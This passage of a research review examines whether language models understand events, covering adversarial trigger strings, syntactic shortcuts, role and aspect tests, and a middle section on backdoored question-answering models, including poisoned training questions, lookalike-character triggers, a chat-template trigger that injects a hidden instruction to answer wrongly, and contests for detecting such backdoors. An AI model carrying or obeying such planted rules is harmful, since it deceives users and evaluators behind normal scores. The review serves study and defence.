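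The researchers used 2,000 questions to search for the strings and tested them on other questions. They ran the search against two copies of BiDAF, the reading-comprehension model from earlier sections, then tried the strings on three models that the search had not used. The table shows how often, in percent, each model returned exactly the false answer.

| Question word (number of questions) | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
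|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why (155) | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who (1,109) | 34.4 | 28.9 | 7.3 | 33.5 |
| When (713) | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Where (478) | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

QANet has a different design from BiDAF. The last two models are BiDAF with different word representations. One uses ELMo, which takes the surrounding text into account, and the other builds each word's representation from its letters.

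A version of the "why" string also changed a model's answer to a question about why a university had fewer applicants, which was originally "crime and poverty".

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 72% of "why" questions, but that result is for the ELMo model alone, with a shortened string. Wallace and colleagues deleted words from the original string and kept the version that worked best on ELMo, which raised the success rate on that model from 49.7% to 72.9% (113 of the 155 questions). The original string's success rate ranged from 14% to 50% across four models.

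These rates also include questions that the models already answered wrongly without the added string. BiDAF's exact match on "why" questions, for example, was only 32.3% without it. The rates measure how often the models took their answer from the string, not how often the string turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Question type and neighbouring words

Wallace and colleagues varied the strings to find out why they worked. These are BiDAF's results, again as the percentage of questions on which it returned the false answer:

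| Question word | Whole string | False answer alone | Other words shuffled (average) | Question cut to its first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 96.0 |
| Who | 34.4 | 13.8 | 27.8 | 100 |
| When | 39.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 | 100 |
| Where | 42.9 | 16.9 | 34.8 | 100 |

For "when" questions, adding "january 2014" to the passage was enough to make the model give that date as its answer more than a quarter of the time. This is the entity-type shortcut again, since a date looks like an answer to any question about time. Reasons have no such recognisable form, and "to kill american people" almost never worked alone, so nearly all of the effect on "why" questions came from the words beside it and their order.

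The successful trigger for "why" questions contained the word "because". Among words that occur within four words before an answer in SQuAD, "because" is the most strongly associated with "why" questions. But this association isn't enough to explain the result. The researchers also built strings by drawing at random from the ten words most associated with each question type. The best of twenty such strings for "why" questions never worked on BiDAF, although it contained "because". Five other words separated "because" from the false answer in that string, compared with only a colon in the successful trigger. BiDAF may have needed the two to be close together. A model that connected causes to their effects would not link killing people to a fall in university applications, however close the words were.

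Wallace and colleagues conclude from the last column of the table that the models rely heavily on question type. When the question was just "why?", BiDAF chose the false answer 96% of the time. In the first column, where BiDAF had the full question, the string succeeded only 31.6% of the time, so the rest of the question must have kept the model from choosing the false answer in most cases. BiDAF clearly used more than question type, but it could have been matching words, so this doesn't show that it understood the event.

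The same method produced far larger effects in natural language inference (NLI). Adding "nobody" to the front of the hypothesis made one model label 99.4% of entailment pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most associated with contradiction in the training data. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since "nobody" can change what a sentence means, but adding "championship" instead changed 98.4% of the same model's answers on these pairs to "neutral".

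Hardly any word could push the models the other way, towards entailment. Adding words to contradiction pairs lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with words shared by the two sentences. If so, a fixed word can't reliably push them towards entailment, because it won't appear in every premise.

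### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

BiDAF and similar models are small and old. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models rely on a less visible cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence, meaning its sequence of parts of speech. If questions about geography usually share one pattern, a model might learn to give geographical answers to any question with that pattern, whatever the words mean.

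In their main experiment on factual knowledge, the researchers created this link themselves. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences to complete, each pairing two names, such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with changed wording, and with each kind of fact in a pattern that belonged to another. The table shows the percentage of correct completions for the 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, with the researchers' wording for facts about countries as an example.

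| Change | Example | Usual pattern | Another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13 | 24 |
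| New structure, same meaning | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 84 | 50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when a question used the grammatical pattern of another kind of fact, but barely changed when antonyms replaced words in the usual pattern. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. In their example, a model still answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". But the pattern alone rarely produced the right answer. With random words in the usual pattern, the six models they fine-tuned got only 7% to 28% right.

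The antonyms are also weaker evidence than they seem. To "lack a detachment" from something is, if anything, to be attached to it, so the example in the table doesn't reverse the meaning of the original. (Other examples do, such as one saying that two things rarely connect.)

A more basic problem is that the researchers kept every sentence vague to avoid revealing the kind of fact, which left the pattern as the main clue to the answer they wanted. One model had learned to complete a sentence about the United Kingdom with its capital, London. When given the pattern for countries instead, it wrote "England". Anything with "a fundamental association" with the United Kingdom would fit the sentence, and England surely has one. A model that follows the pattern in this case is using the best evidence it has.

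The experiment shows that language models, including the larger ones in the range tested, can learn to treat a sentence pattern as a sign of what is being asked. We can't infer from it how often they do so with ordinary questions, whose words make clear what the question is about. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

### Backdoors in SQuAD models

Researchers can test more cleanly whether normal scores would reveal a rule if they plant the rule themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this with BERT and XLNet, another language model of the period, in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020). Their backdoor made a model choose its answer from any sentence containing certain words. The sentences they added read fairly naturally. One, in a passage about the Denver Broncos' uniforms, has the team's general manager, John Elway, say, "We're not going to get clear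 until we see the potato in the uniform".

The researchers tried three versions of the backdoor in each model, with different kinds of trigger words.

| Model | Exact match without backdoor | Exact match with backdoor | Answers taken from the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.1 | 79.3–79.6 | 83.0–92.5% |
| XLNet | 81.5 | 81.1–81.3 | 78.8–97.5% |

The middle columns show scores on ordinary SQuAD questions, which the backdoor lowered by less than one point. Anyone choosing between the models by these scores would have no reason to suspect the tampered ones. The backdoor could also be set to activate only when two particular words appear together, so checking suspicious words one at a time might not expose it.

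Zhang and colleagues also asked people whether the added sentences would change their answers, and they said yes in 21% of cases. Some of the sentences must therefore have interfered with the passage or confused readers. Even so, the models followed the planted sentence far more often than people said it would change their answers.

Models with a backdoor didn't always score normally on ordinary questions. When the researchers built the backdoor using news articles from NewsQA and then tested BERT on SQuAD, exact match on ordinary questions was only 58% to 59%. A backdoor is harder to notice if the person planting it has data similar to the test data.

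*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes a rule with even less connection to the question. When a few letters of any question were replaced with lookalike characters, the backdoored BERT answered with an unrelated sentence from the passage, such as "An apple a day keeps the doctor away". Tampering with 27 of about 92,000 training questions made the rule work more than 90% of the time.

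Three backdoored versions of this model had exact-match scores between 79.9 and 80.9 on ordinary questions. These are at least as high as the untampered model's score, which the paper gives as 79.74 in one place and 78.74 in another. Another variant used a question written by a language model as the cue, so there was no fixed phrase to find. Its scores on ordinary questions also stayed at about 80.

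These experiments prove that a model can score well on SQuAD while containing a rule that has nothing to do with events. The researchers planted that rule, so the experiments don't show that an unaltered model contains one. The rule also didn't produce the good score, because the cue that triggers it is normally missing from the test set. The backdoored BERT scored 79 or 80 the same way the original did, whether by understanding the passages, matching words or both. A shortcut learned from ordinary data, by contrast, raises the score because it works on ordinary test questions.

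Planted rules can stay hidden in more recent systems too. Khilar's small language model agrees with a user's wrong suggestion after the words "Quartz ledger:", but it gets about 88% of ordinary prompts right, the same as before the tampering. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the backdoor is in the retriever, the part of a question-answering system that finds documents for the language model to read. F1 on ordinary questions changed by at most 1.92 points, while activating the backdoor lowered F1 by 19 to 31 points.

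That study also shows that a test's average score can hide a rule even when some of the questions contain its cue. On 90 unaltered questions that happened to contain the word "author", F1 was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retriever. If 2% of a test's questions contained that word and F1 fell by 30 points on those questions, the overall score would fall by only 0.6 points.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing the phrase

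Ordinary test questions can't be relied on to expose a backdoor, so researchers have tried examining the models themselves. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, organised contests to detect tampered models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. Two rounds covered extractive question answering, with 840 models in September 2021 and 360 in August 2023. Across the whole programme, roughly half the models had backdoors.

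To be included in the 2023 round, a backdoored model had to score above 75% F1 on ordinary questions and above 75% F1 at giving the planted answer when the trigger was present. Because models with lower scores on ordinary questions were excluded, the round can't be used to estimate how often a backdoor damages a model's normal performance.

Contestants' programs had to estimate how likely each model was to have been tampered with. The contest scored them by ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The programs good enough for the organisers' later analysis averaged 0.884 in 2021 and 0.935 in 2023.

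In the 2021 round, these programs correctly classified 77% of models whose trigger was a phrase and 89% of the rest. In 2023, accuracy depended on the kind of model, at 94% for MobileBERT and 74% for a small version of RoBERTa. The kind of trigger made no noticeable difference that year.

Backdoors could be detected even when they worked poorly. Reese and colleagues also tested the 2023 programs on models with unreliable backdoors, which mostly scored between 10% and 40% F1 at giving the planted answer. The typical program's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

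Detecting a backdoor is easier than explaining how it works inside the model. One RoBERTa model from the 2023 round answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage. To look for a feature that corresponded to this planted rule, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They compared passages containing "playfully" with ordinary passages and with passages containing "talkative", a word with no planted effect. The tampered model differed from a clean one in several layers, but it also differed on the harmless passages, so they couldn't conclude that they had found the rule.

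### Backdoors as extreme spurious cues

Detection programs in TrojAI often raised false alarms on clean models. Reese and colleagues found that some of these models had what they call "natural trojans", rules learned by accident that behave much like planted ones. Their example is an image classifier that learns to associate cows with grass.

One of the programme's two main detection methods works backwards from a model's behaviour to find a phrase that triggers it. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar search on models nobody had tampered with and also found effective phrases. Finding a phrase that controls a model's answers therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

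*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats a backdoor as an extreme case of a spurious cue. Suppose a third of the examples in an NLI training set are contradictions. About a third of the examples containing an ordinary word like "table" should then be contradictions. That share might be 80% for a natural cue such as "nobody" and 100% for a planted phrase, because the attacker also chose the labels. Training rewards the model for using any of these regularities, and the planted one is the most reliable.

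This view suggests a defence. He and colleagues measured how strongly words and sentence structures were associated with each label in tampered training data for text classifiers. The planted cues stood out from the natural ones, and removing the examples that contained them before training prevented most of the attacks. The defence worked best against inserted words and phrases.

The comparison helps explain how models learn, but a natural cue such as "nobody" or "because" usually has some connection to the task, while "playfully" is unrelated to who did what in a passage. A model can also combine a natural cue with other evidence, as BiDAF apparently did when it had the whole question, whereas a successful backdoor overrides all other evidence.

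### Cues planted in the prompt

Language models can also pick up a cue from the worked examples in a prompt, without further training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Lazy Learners*, added a cue, such as a particular word, to the examples with one particular answer. They then tested models including versions of GPT-2 and OPT on items that contained the cue but had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell, and larger models tended to be more susceptible.

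The tasks were mainly text classification, so the result doesn't transfer directly to questions about events. It is also weaker evidence against the models than a fixed trigger phrase, because the model can infer what the user wants only from the examples in the prompt, and in those examples the cue always appears with one answer. Larger models may follow the cue more because they are better at finding patterns in examples, including unintended ones.

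*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) puts the planted rule in the chat template, the file that formats a conversation for a language model. When a user's message contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers tested models from several families on SQuAD questions without the passages, so the models had to answer from memory.

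Each condition used 500 questions. Average accuracy was 89.6% under normal conditions. It barely changed when the trigger phrase appeared with an ordinary template, or when the template was altered without the phrase. When the phrase and the altered template appeared together, accuracy fell clearly for every model.

Testing the phrase and the template separately shows that "please answer precisely" was not itself a universal trigger. The wrong answers came from the hidden instruction, which the models had to understand in order to follow. They could still have been able to answer, for instance, that Tesla's father wanted him to become a priest. This failure would look to an outside tester much like BiDAF's answer "to kill american people", but here the model was following its prompt.

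## Do models track who did what, and whether it was finished?

Two sentences can use almost the same words but describe different events, for instance when two participants swap roles or an action stops before it is complete. A model that relies on word overlap is likely to miss either change.

### Roles and sentence structure

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether models represent roles separately from sentence structure. They wrote 94 simple sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four variants of each:

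| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Swapped roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The important comparison is between two sentences that keep the nouns and verb of the original, "The lawyer saved the author". "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event in the passive, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the original's structure but describes a different event. If a model's representations mainly reflect who did what, the original should be closer to the passive sentence than to the other one.

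The researchers used BERT, GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion. All four had learned only to predict words, with no later training to follow instructions. For each sentence, the researchers took the list of numbers that a model's last layer produced at one token, usually the final full stop. They compared two such lists, *u* and *v*, by cosine similarity:

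cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.

In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the role swap, "The author saved the lawyer", than to the passive sentence. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they judged the passive sentence to be closer. On average, they rated the role swap about as different from the original as the variant that changed the words, structure and roles together.

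The role-swapped sentence has a small advantage in wording, because the passive sentence adds "was" and "by". The result fits what Rizwan and colleagues found with the spoon and the cupcake. In both cases, the models could still represent roles in a way that barely affects overall similarity.

### Roles in attention heads

Denning and colleagues looked for such information by training a simple classifier to decide from a model's internal activity whether two sentences had the same roles. A classifier could have succeeded on the lawyer sentences by checking the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", so the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve structures, such as "The man gave the milk to the woman" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained the classifier on ten structures, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 pairs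 of test structures.

Using the same kind of representation as before, the classifier mostly scored below 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on one layer of GPT-2, but its accuracy there ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures it had to judge. The classifier had probably learned something about particular structures that did not carry over to others.

The results were much better for BERT's *attention heads*. Each head assigns weights that determine how much each word's new representation draws on every other word. The classifier reached 79% accuracy with the weights from just one of BERT's 144 heads, and its accuracy hardly depended on how much the two sentences' structures differed. In that head, the weight from the verb to the agent was higher than the weight from the verb to the patient, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence.

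A head can carry roles clearly while the overall representation reflects them weakly because each layer of BERT mixes the output of twelve heads and then transforms it further. The result also encodes the words themselves, their positions and the grammar. The two tests also used different data. The researchers tested the heads using selected weights between the verb and the nouns, whereas the first test used only the activity at one token. Information about roles may be stored at other tokens.

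About 70% of the people who rated these sentences judged pairs with the same roles more similar than pairs with opposite roles. They weren't asked who gave the milk to whom, so BERT's 79% doesn't mean it identifies roles better than people do.

Denning and colleagues also chose not to ask the models questions, because a model might fail by misunderstanding a word like "agent". A plain question such as "Who was saved?" would largely avoid that problem. Their results don't show whether the models could answer such a question, or whether BERT uses what its heads encode when it predicts a word.

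### A parking ticket from a brake

Tracking roles also involves knowing what can fill them. A person can give a car a parking ticket, but a brake can't. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether language models give higher probabilities to sentences about possible events than to sentences about impossible ones. They varied how typical the event was and how closely its last word was related to the rest of the sentence. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", with these endings:

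| Last word | Event | Related to the rest of the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | Possible and typical | Yes |
| patient | Possible but unusual | Yes |
| guest | Possible but unusual | No |
| medication | Impossible | Yes |
| stamp | Impossible | No |

Each English comparison used 154 sentence pairs. The 35 models, which included versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, had not been trained to follow instructions. They usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than either impossible ending, though they made more mistakes with "medication" than with "stamp".

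The hardest comparison paired a sentence about an unusual but possible event with one about an impossible event that used a word related to the rest of the sentence. For example, one sentence had an explorer giving a parking ticket, which is possible, and the other had a brake giving it, which is not. Every model tested on this comparison preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time. Average accuracy was also below chance on 57 pairs in Mandarin.

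Larger models did no better. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. Scores on the other comparisons generally improved with training, but on this one no size ever scored above chance.

These results cast doubt on easier tests that contrast an impossible event with a typical one, such as a laptop buying a teacher and a teacher buying a laptop, because a model can pass those tests by preferring familiar combinations of words. The results are weaker evidence that a model would answer a question wrongly, since Michaelov and colleagues found that more common words also had an advantage. A model could rank "medication" above "guest" and still correctly answer whether a medication can discover a cure.

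### Why "was running" implies "ran"

In the earlier example, if Ann was running in the park, then she ran there, but she may never have finished the circle she was drawing. This is because running has no built-in end, and part of a run is still running. Linguists call an event like running an *activity*.

Building a gazebo has a built-in end, which is when the gazebo is complete. Linguists call this kind of event an *accomplishment*. The carpenter hasn't built a gazebo until that point, so a carpenter who was building one may never have finished it.

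The whole phrase matters, and not just the verb. Swimming in a lake is an activity, but swimming across a lake is an accomplishment.

This contrast is known as the *imperfective paradox*, after the grammatical term for forms that present an event as ongoing. The puzzle is how "was building a gazebo" can be true when no gazebo is ever built. The linguist David Dowty proposed in the 1970s that such a sentence is true if the carpenter finishes in every "inertia world", meaning every way things could continue without interruption. The real world may not be one of these, because a storm could stop the work.

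### Seven models on unfinished actions

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, turned the contrast into a natural language inference test called ImperfectiveNLI. It has 100 accomplishment verbs and 100 activity verbs, each with and without an interruption, which makes 400 items in four conditions:

| Condition | Hypothesis | Premise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
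| Accomplishment | The carpenter built a gazebo. | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | Unknown |
| Activity | The athletes ran on the track. | The athletes were running on the track. | True |
| Interrupted accomplishment | The carpenter built a gazebo. | The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed it. | False |
| Interrupted activity | The athletes ran on the track. | The athletes were running on the track, but it started to hail. | True |

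The prompt told each model to act as a strict logician, use only the text and make no common-sense assumptions. These are the shares of correct answers for seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Model | Accomplishment | Activity | Interrupted accomplishment | Interrupted activity | Awareness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
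| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The last column measures whether a model treats the two kinds of event differently:

gap = (share of activities answered "True") − (share of accomplishments answered "True")

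The gap is calculated only from uninterrupted items. Llama-3.1 answered "True" at a rate of 0.98 both for activities, where that answer is correct, and for accomplishments, where it is not. Its gap, the difference between the two rates, is 0. A model that always answered correctly would have a gap of 1.

A program that answered "True" to everything would also have a gap of 0 and a perfect score on activities. Six of the seven models behaved much like that program on uninterrupted items. Ma and Miyao suggest that these models follow the rule "if someone was doing it, they did it", whatever the verb. This rule is close to word matching, because the hypothesis repeats the premise except for the form of the verb.

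The models may also have been biased against answering "Unknown". In this test, that answer is correct only for uninterrupted accomplishments, so a model that seldom gave it would fail this condition even if it could distinguish the two kinds of event.

### When a storm destroys the gazebo

No model got even half of the interrupted accomplishments right, although an explicit interruption should make the answer easier. Ma and Miyao conclude that the models are so strongly biased towards goals succeeding that they fail to use the text that follows. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model could also be marked wrong for answering "Unknown".

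"Unknown" is a defensible answer to the gazebo example. The storm may have destroyed a half-built gazebo or one the carpenter had just finished, and the carpenter may have started again afterwards. A reader would normally assume that the work was incomplete, but the prompt forbids such assumptions.

Some of the scores suggest that models gave this answer. Under a different prompt, Gemma 2 answered "Unknown" for every uninterrupted accomplishment and got every activity wrong, interrupted or not. It was right on only 0.03 of interrupted accomplishments, most likely because it answered "Unknown" there too. A larger version of Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.91 on accomplishments without an interruption but only 0.53 on those with one. A model that leaves open whether the carpenter finished seems unlikely to answer that the work was finished when the text adds a storm.

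The type of verb also made a difference. On interrupted items, the seven models averaged 46% for verbs of movement towards a goal, such as "cross", and 18% for verbs of creation, such as "build" or "knit". The 46% figure comes from only eight verbs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Prompts and model size

Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts. One stated the linguistic rule, including that "was building" does not imply completion. Another asked the model to reason about whether the action had an endpoint and reached it. The third asked for three situations in which the action takes place without the result. In each cell, the first number is the score on uninterrupted accomplishments and the second is the score on uninterrupted activities.

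| Model | Original prompt | Rule stated | Reasoning first | Three failures first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.98 |

For most models, the prompts that helped with accomplishments, such as building a gazebo, hurt with activities, such as running. Asking for three failures made Llama-3.1 swap one blanket answer for another, but a tester who looked only at the accomplishments would think the prompt had solved the problem. That prompt is also misleading for activities, because it asks for three ways athletes could be running without having run, and there are none.

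Stating the rule in the prompt helped Qwen2.5 most, raising its awareness gap from 0.44 to 0.63. The same prompt had no effect on DeepSeek, even though it almost gives the answer.

Size helped more than prompting did. With the original prompt, Qwen2.5 had these scores on uninterrupted items:

| Parameters | Accomplishment | Activity | Awareness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
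| 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 14 billion | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 32 billion | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 72 billion | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the model half its size, although Ma and Miyao describe the improvement as steady. The jump to 0.91 is still large, and it shows that how well larger models can do can't be predicted from the near-zero scores of smaller ones.

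### A distinction that answers may ignore

Ma and Miyao also looked inside BERT for the source of the errors, measuring the cosine similarity between phrases like "was building" and "built". The two phrases were slightly less similar for verbs of creation (about 0.85) than for verbs of movement towards a goal (about 0.88). Yet the seven language models made more errors on verbs of creation. If the errors came from confusing the two forms, they should have been more common for verbs of movement, where the forms were more alike.

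The researchers conclude that models represent the difference between a process and its result, but that an expectation of success overrides it when they answer. That may be true, but this evidence is thin. BERT was not one of the seven models that answered the questions. The correlation of −0.97 between similarity and error is based on only four classes of verb. And BERT may represent "was building" and "built" differently because their grammar differs, rather than because it represents whether a gazebo exists. A better test would check whether the internal activity of the model that gives the answers distinguishes finished from unfinished events in sentences with similar grammar.

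### What readers infer

Three native speakers checked ImperfectiveNLI's sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity, but did not judge the labels. Other research suggests that many readers would disagree with some of those labels. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 native English speakers whether "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily means "I ate a strawberry", and asked the same about dozens of other phrases.

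For activities, nearly everyone answered "yes", as the theory predicts. The theory predicts "no" for the 30 phrases with a built-in end, but answers leaned clearly that way for only four: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. Answers leaned towards "yes" for 14 and were split for the other 12.

One participant said they estimated how likely the person was to complete the action. That explains why strawberries and novels got different answers, since people usually finish a strawberry but often abandon a novel. A model that infers completion from "was eating a strawberry" therefore makes the same inference as many people, even when the question contains the word "necessarily". But people's answers varied with the action, while six of the models in ImperfectiveNLI answered "True" for at least 94% of accomplishments of every kind. This uniformity is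 better evidence that the models follow a crude rule than any single wrong answer would be.

In a follow-up, *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (2025), Pruś, Steedman and Lopez added an explicit interruption to each sentence, such as a bird stealing the strawberry. If people had answered "yes" only because they hadn't imagined an interruption, they should now answer "no". Answers shifted significantly towards "no" for almost half of the 20 accomplishments. For some of the others, such as writing a novel, most people had already answered "no".

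In other cases, the interruption didn't settle whether the action was finished. People remained divided over whether someone who gave up before the last chapter "read a book", perhaps because the phrase can also mean spending time reading one, as in "read a book for an afternoon". If someone peeling an orange finds that it is rotten and throws it away, they may already have finished peeling it. The example of the gazebo and the storm is unclear in the same way.

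Interruptions can affect people's judgments even about activities. People were less willing to agree that someone "cooked at home" when the cooking stopped early, presumably because they had a particular meal in mind. ImperfectiveNLI classes "cook" as an activity, so it labels "cooked" as true after any interruption.

### GPT-4 on the same phrases

Pruś and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the questions, requiring a "yes" or "no" answer. This format removes the problem of models that avoid "Unknown", since "no" covers both an event that certainly didn't finish and one that may not have. They asked each question 100 times at each of three randomness settings. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers for some of the phrases.

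| Phrase | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| build a house | 0 | 0 |
| write a novel | 0 | 0 |
| eat a strawberry | 94 | 0 |
| drink a pint of beer | 94 | 0 |
| read a book | 0 | 85 |
| listen to music | 100 | 100 |
| study history | 25 | 100 |
| cook at home | 100 | 65 |

GPT-4 answered "no" for houses and novels and "yes" for music, so it did not follow the rule that "was doing" means "did". It did not ignore the rest of the sentence either, since mentioning an interruption reduced the rate of "yes" answers to zero or close to it for almost every accomplishment.

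Oddly, GPT-4 became more willing to say that someone had read a book once the text stated that they never finished it. It also usually denied that a person who was studying history had studied history, unless the sentence included an interruption. People showed neither pattern. GPT-4's answers were also more extreme than those of people, who were often divided on a phrase that the model answered the same way every time. The test used only 44 phrases and one form of question, so the odd answers may reflect the wording of particular sentences.

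Neither Ma and Miyao nor Pruś and colleagues tested a model trained to reason at length before answering. The largest models they used, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4, are also much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. Both already did much better than the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so newer models may make few of these errors.

### Unfinished events in stories

In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell if an action was finished, using short stories because single sentences give a reader little context. They took 16 stories from research on human readers and gave them to GPT-4o and six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 30 versions of each prompt. In one story, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs. The models judged a statement about where she was, and could also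 answer "Both" or "Can't decide".

| Verb form | Statement | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models did as well as people on finished events but far worse on unfinished ones. Removing the rest of the story raised some models' scores and lowered others', but it didn't solve the problem.

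The expected answers for unfinished events are debatable. While Lena was running down the stairs, she wasn't yet at the bottom, but she may well have arrived by the end of the story. ImperfectiveNLI would label such a case "Unknown", and even people gave the expected answer only 61% to 71% of the time. But caution can't explain most of the models' errors, because they answered "True" or "False" in 91% of their responses and mostly treated Lena as having arrived.

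The stories also test whether an unfinished event stays relevant later. In one, Rob either "was washing" or "washed" the dishes while Alisha arranged flowers in a vase, and several sentences later there is a loud noise. People are more likely to attribute the noise to the dishes if Rob "was washing" them, since he may still have been at the sink. The models showed the same tendency, but most attributed the noise to the dishes less often than people did. The larger models came closer to people's answers, although they were not clearly better at judging whether events were complete.

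In a third test, the models filled in the missing letters of a word that could be completed to form a noun from the first event. They produced that noun about a third less often when the incomplete word came at the end of the story than right after the event. Psychologists use this task to see what a reader has in mind. But a language model can still draw on the whole text at the end, so a different completion doesn't show that it has lost track of the event.

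### Whether a goal was reached

*CoRE* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2025) tested whether models can tell from a whole story if someone achieved a goal. In one story, Susan opens an Italian restaurant with a famous chef, and it becomes very successful. In an edited version, the chef knows nothing about Italian food and the restaurant fails. The statement "Susan created a successful business" is true of the first story and false of the second.

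Six models classified such statements as true, false or unsure. The table gives an F1 score for each label. Like token F1, this score combines precision and recall, but it counts items instead of words.

| Model | True | False | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 79 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 77 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 80 | 74 | 19 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 82 | 71 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 70 | 10 |
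| Llama-3.1 8B | 79 | 72 | 0 |

The models usually recognised when a story settled the outcome, but were much worse at recognising when it left the outcome open. This fits the idea that some models tested in ImperfectiveNLI were reluctant to answer "Unknown". Changing the statement to "Susan was creating a successful business" did not change GPT-4o's scores and slightly lowered the other models' scores.

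Vallurupalli and Ferraro also asked models directly whether the ongoing form implies the completed one. GPT-4o's F1 on "True" rose from 37 without the story to 69 with it, while the smaller Llama's fell from 48 to 23. The labels depend on whether the person achieved the goal in the story, which a model can't determine without the story, so this is not a clean test of the imperfective paradox. One of the examples also describes an activity, and if Sam "was sleeping well", then Sam slept well, at least for a while.

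The models had more trouble identifying which facts an outcome depends on. In one example, Sam is afraid of monsters under the bed but sleeps well after Dad gives Sam a "magic" blanket. The blanket probably wouldn't work if Sam didn't trust Dad, but it would work just as well if Sam were a bigger child. When GPT-4o was asked whether reversing a fact would change the outcome, its F1 was 52 for facts that mattered and 59 for facts that didn't, only slightly better than guessing.

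## Do models follow the order and causes of events?

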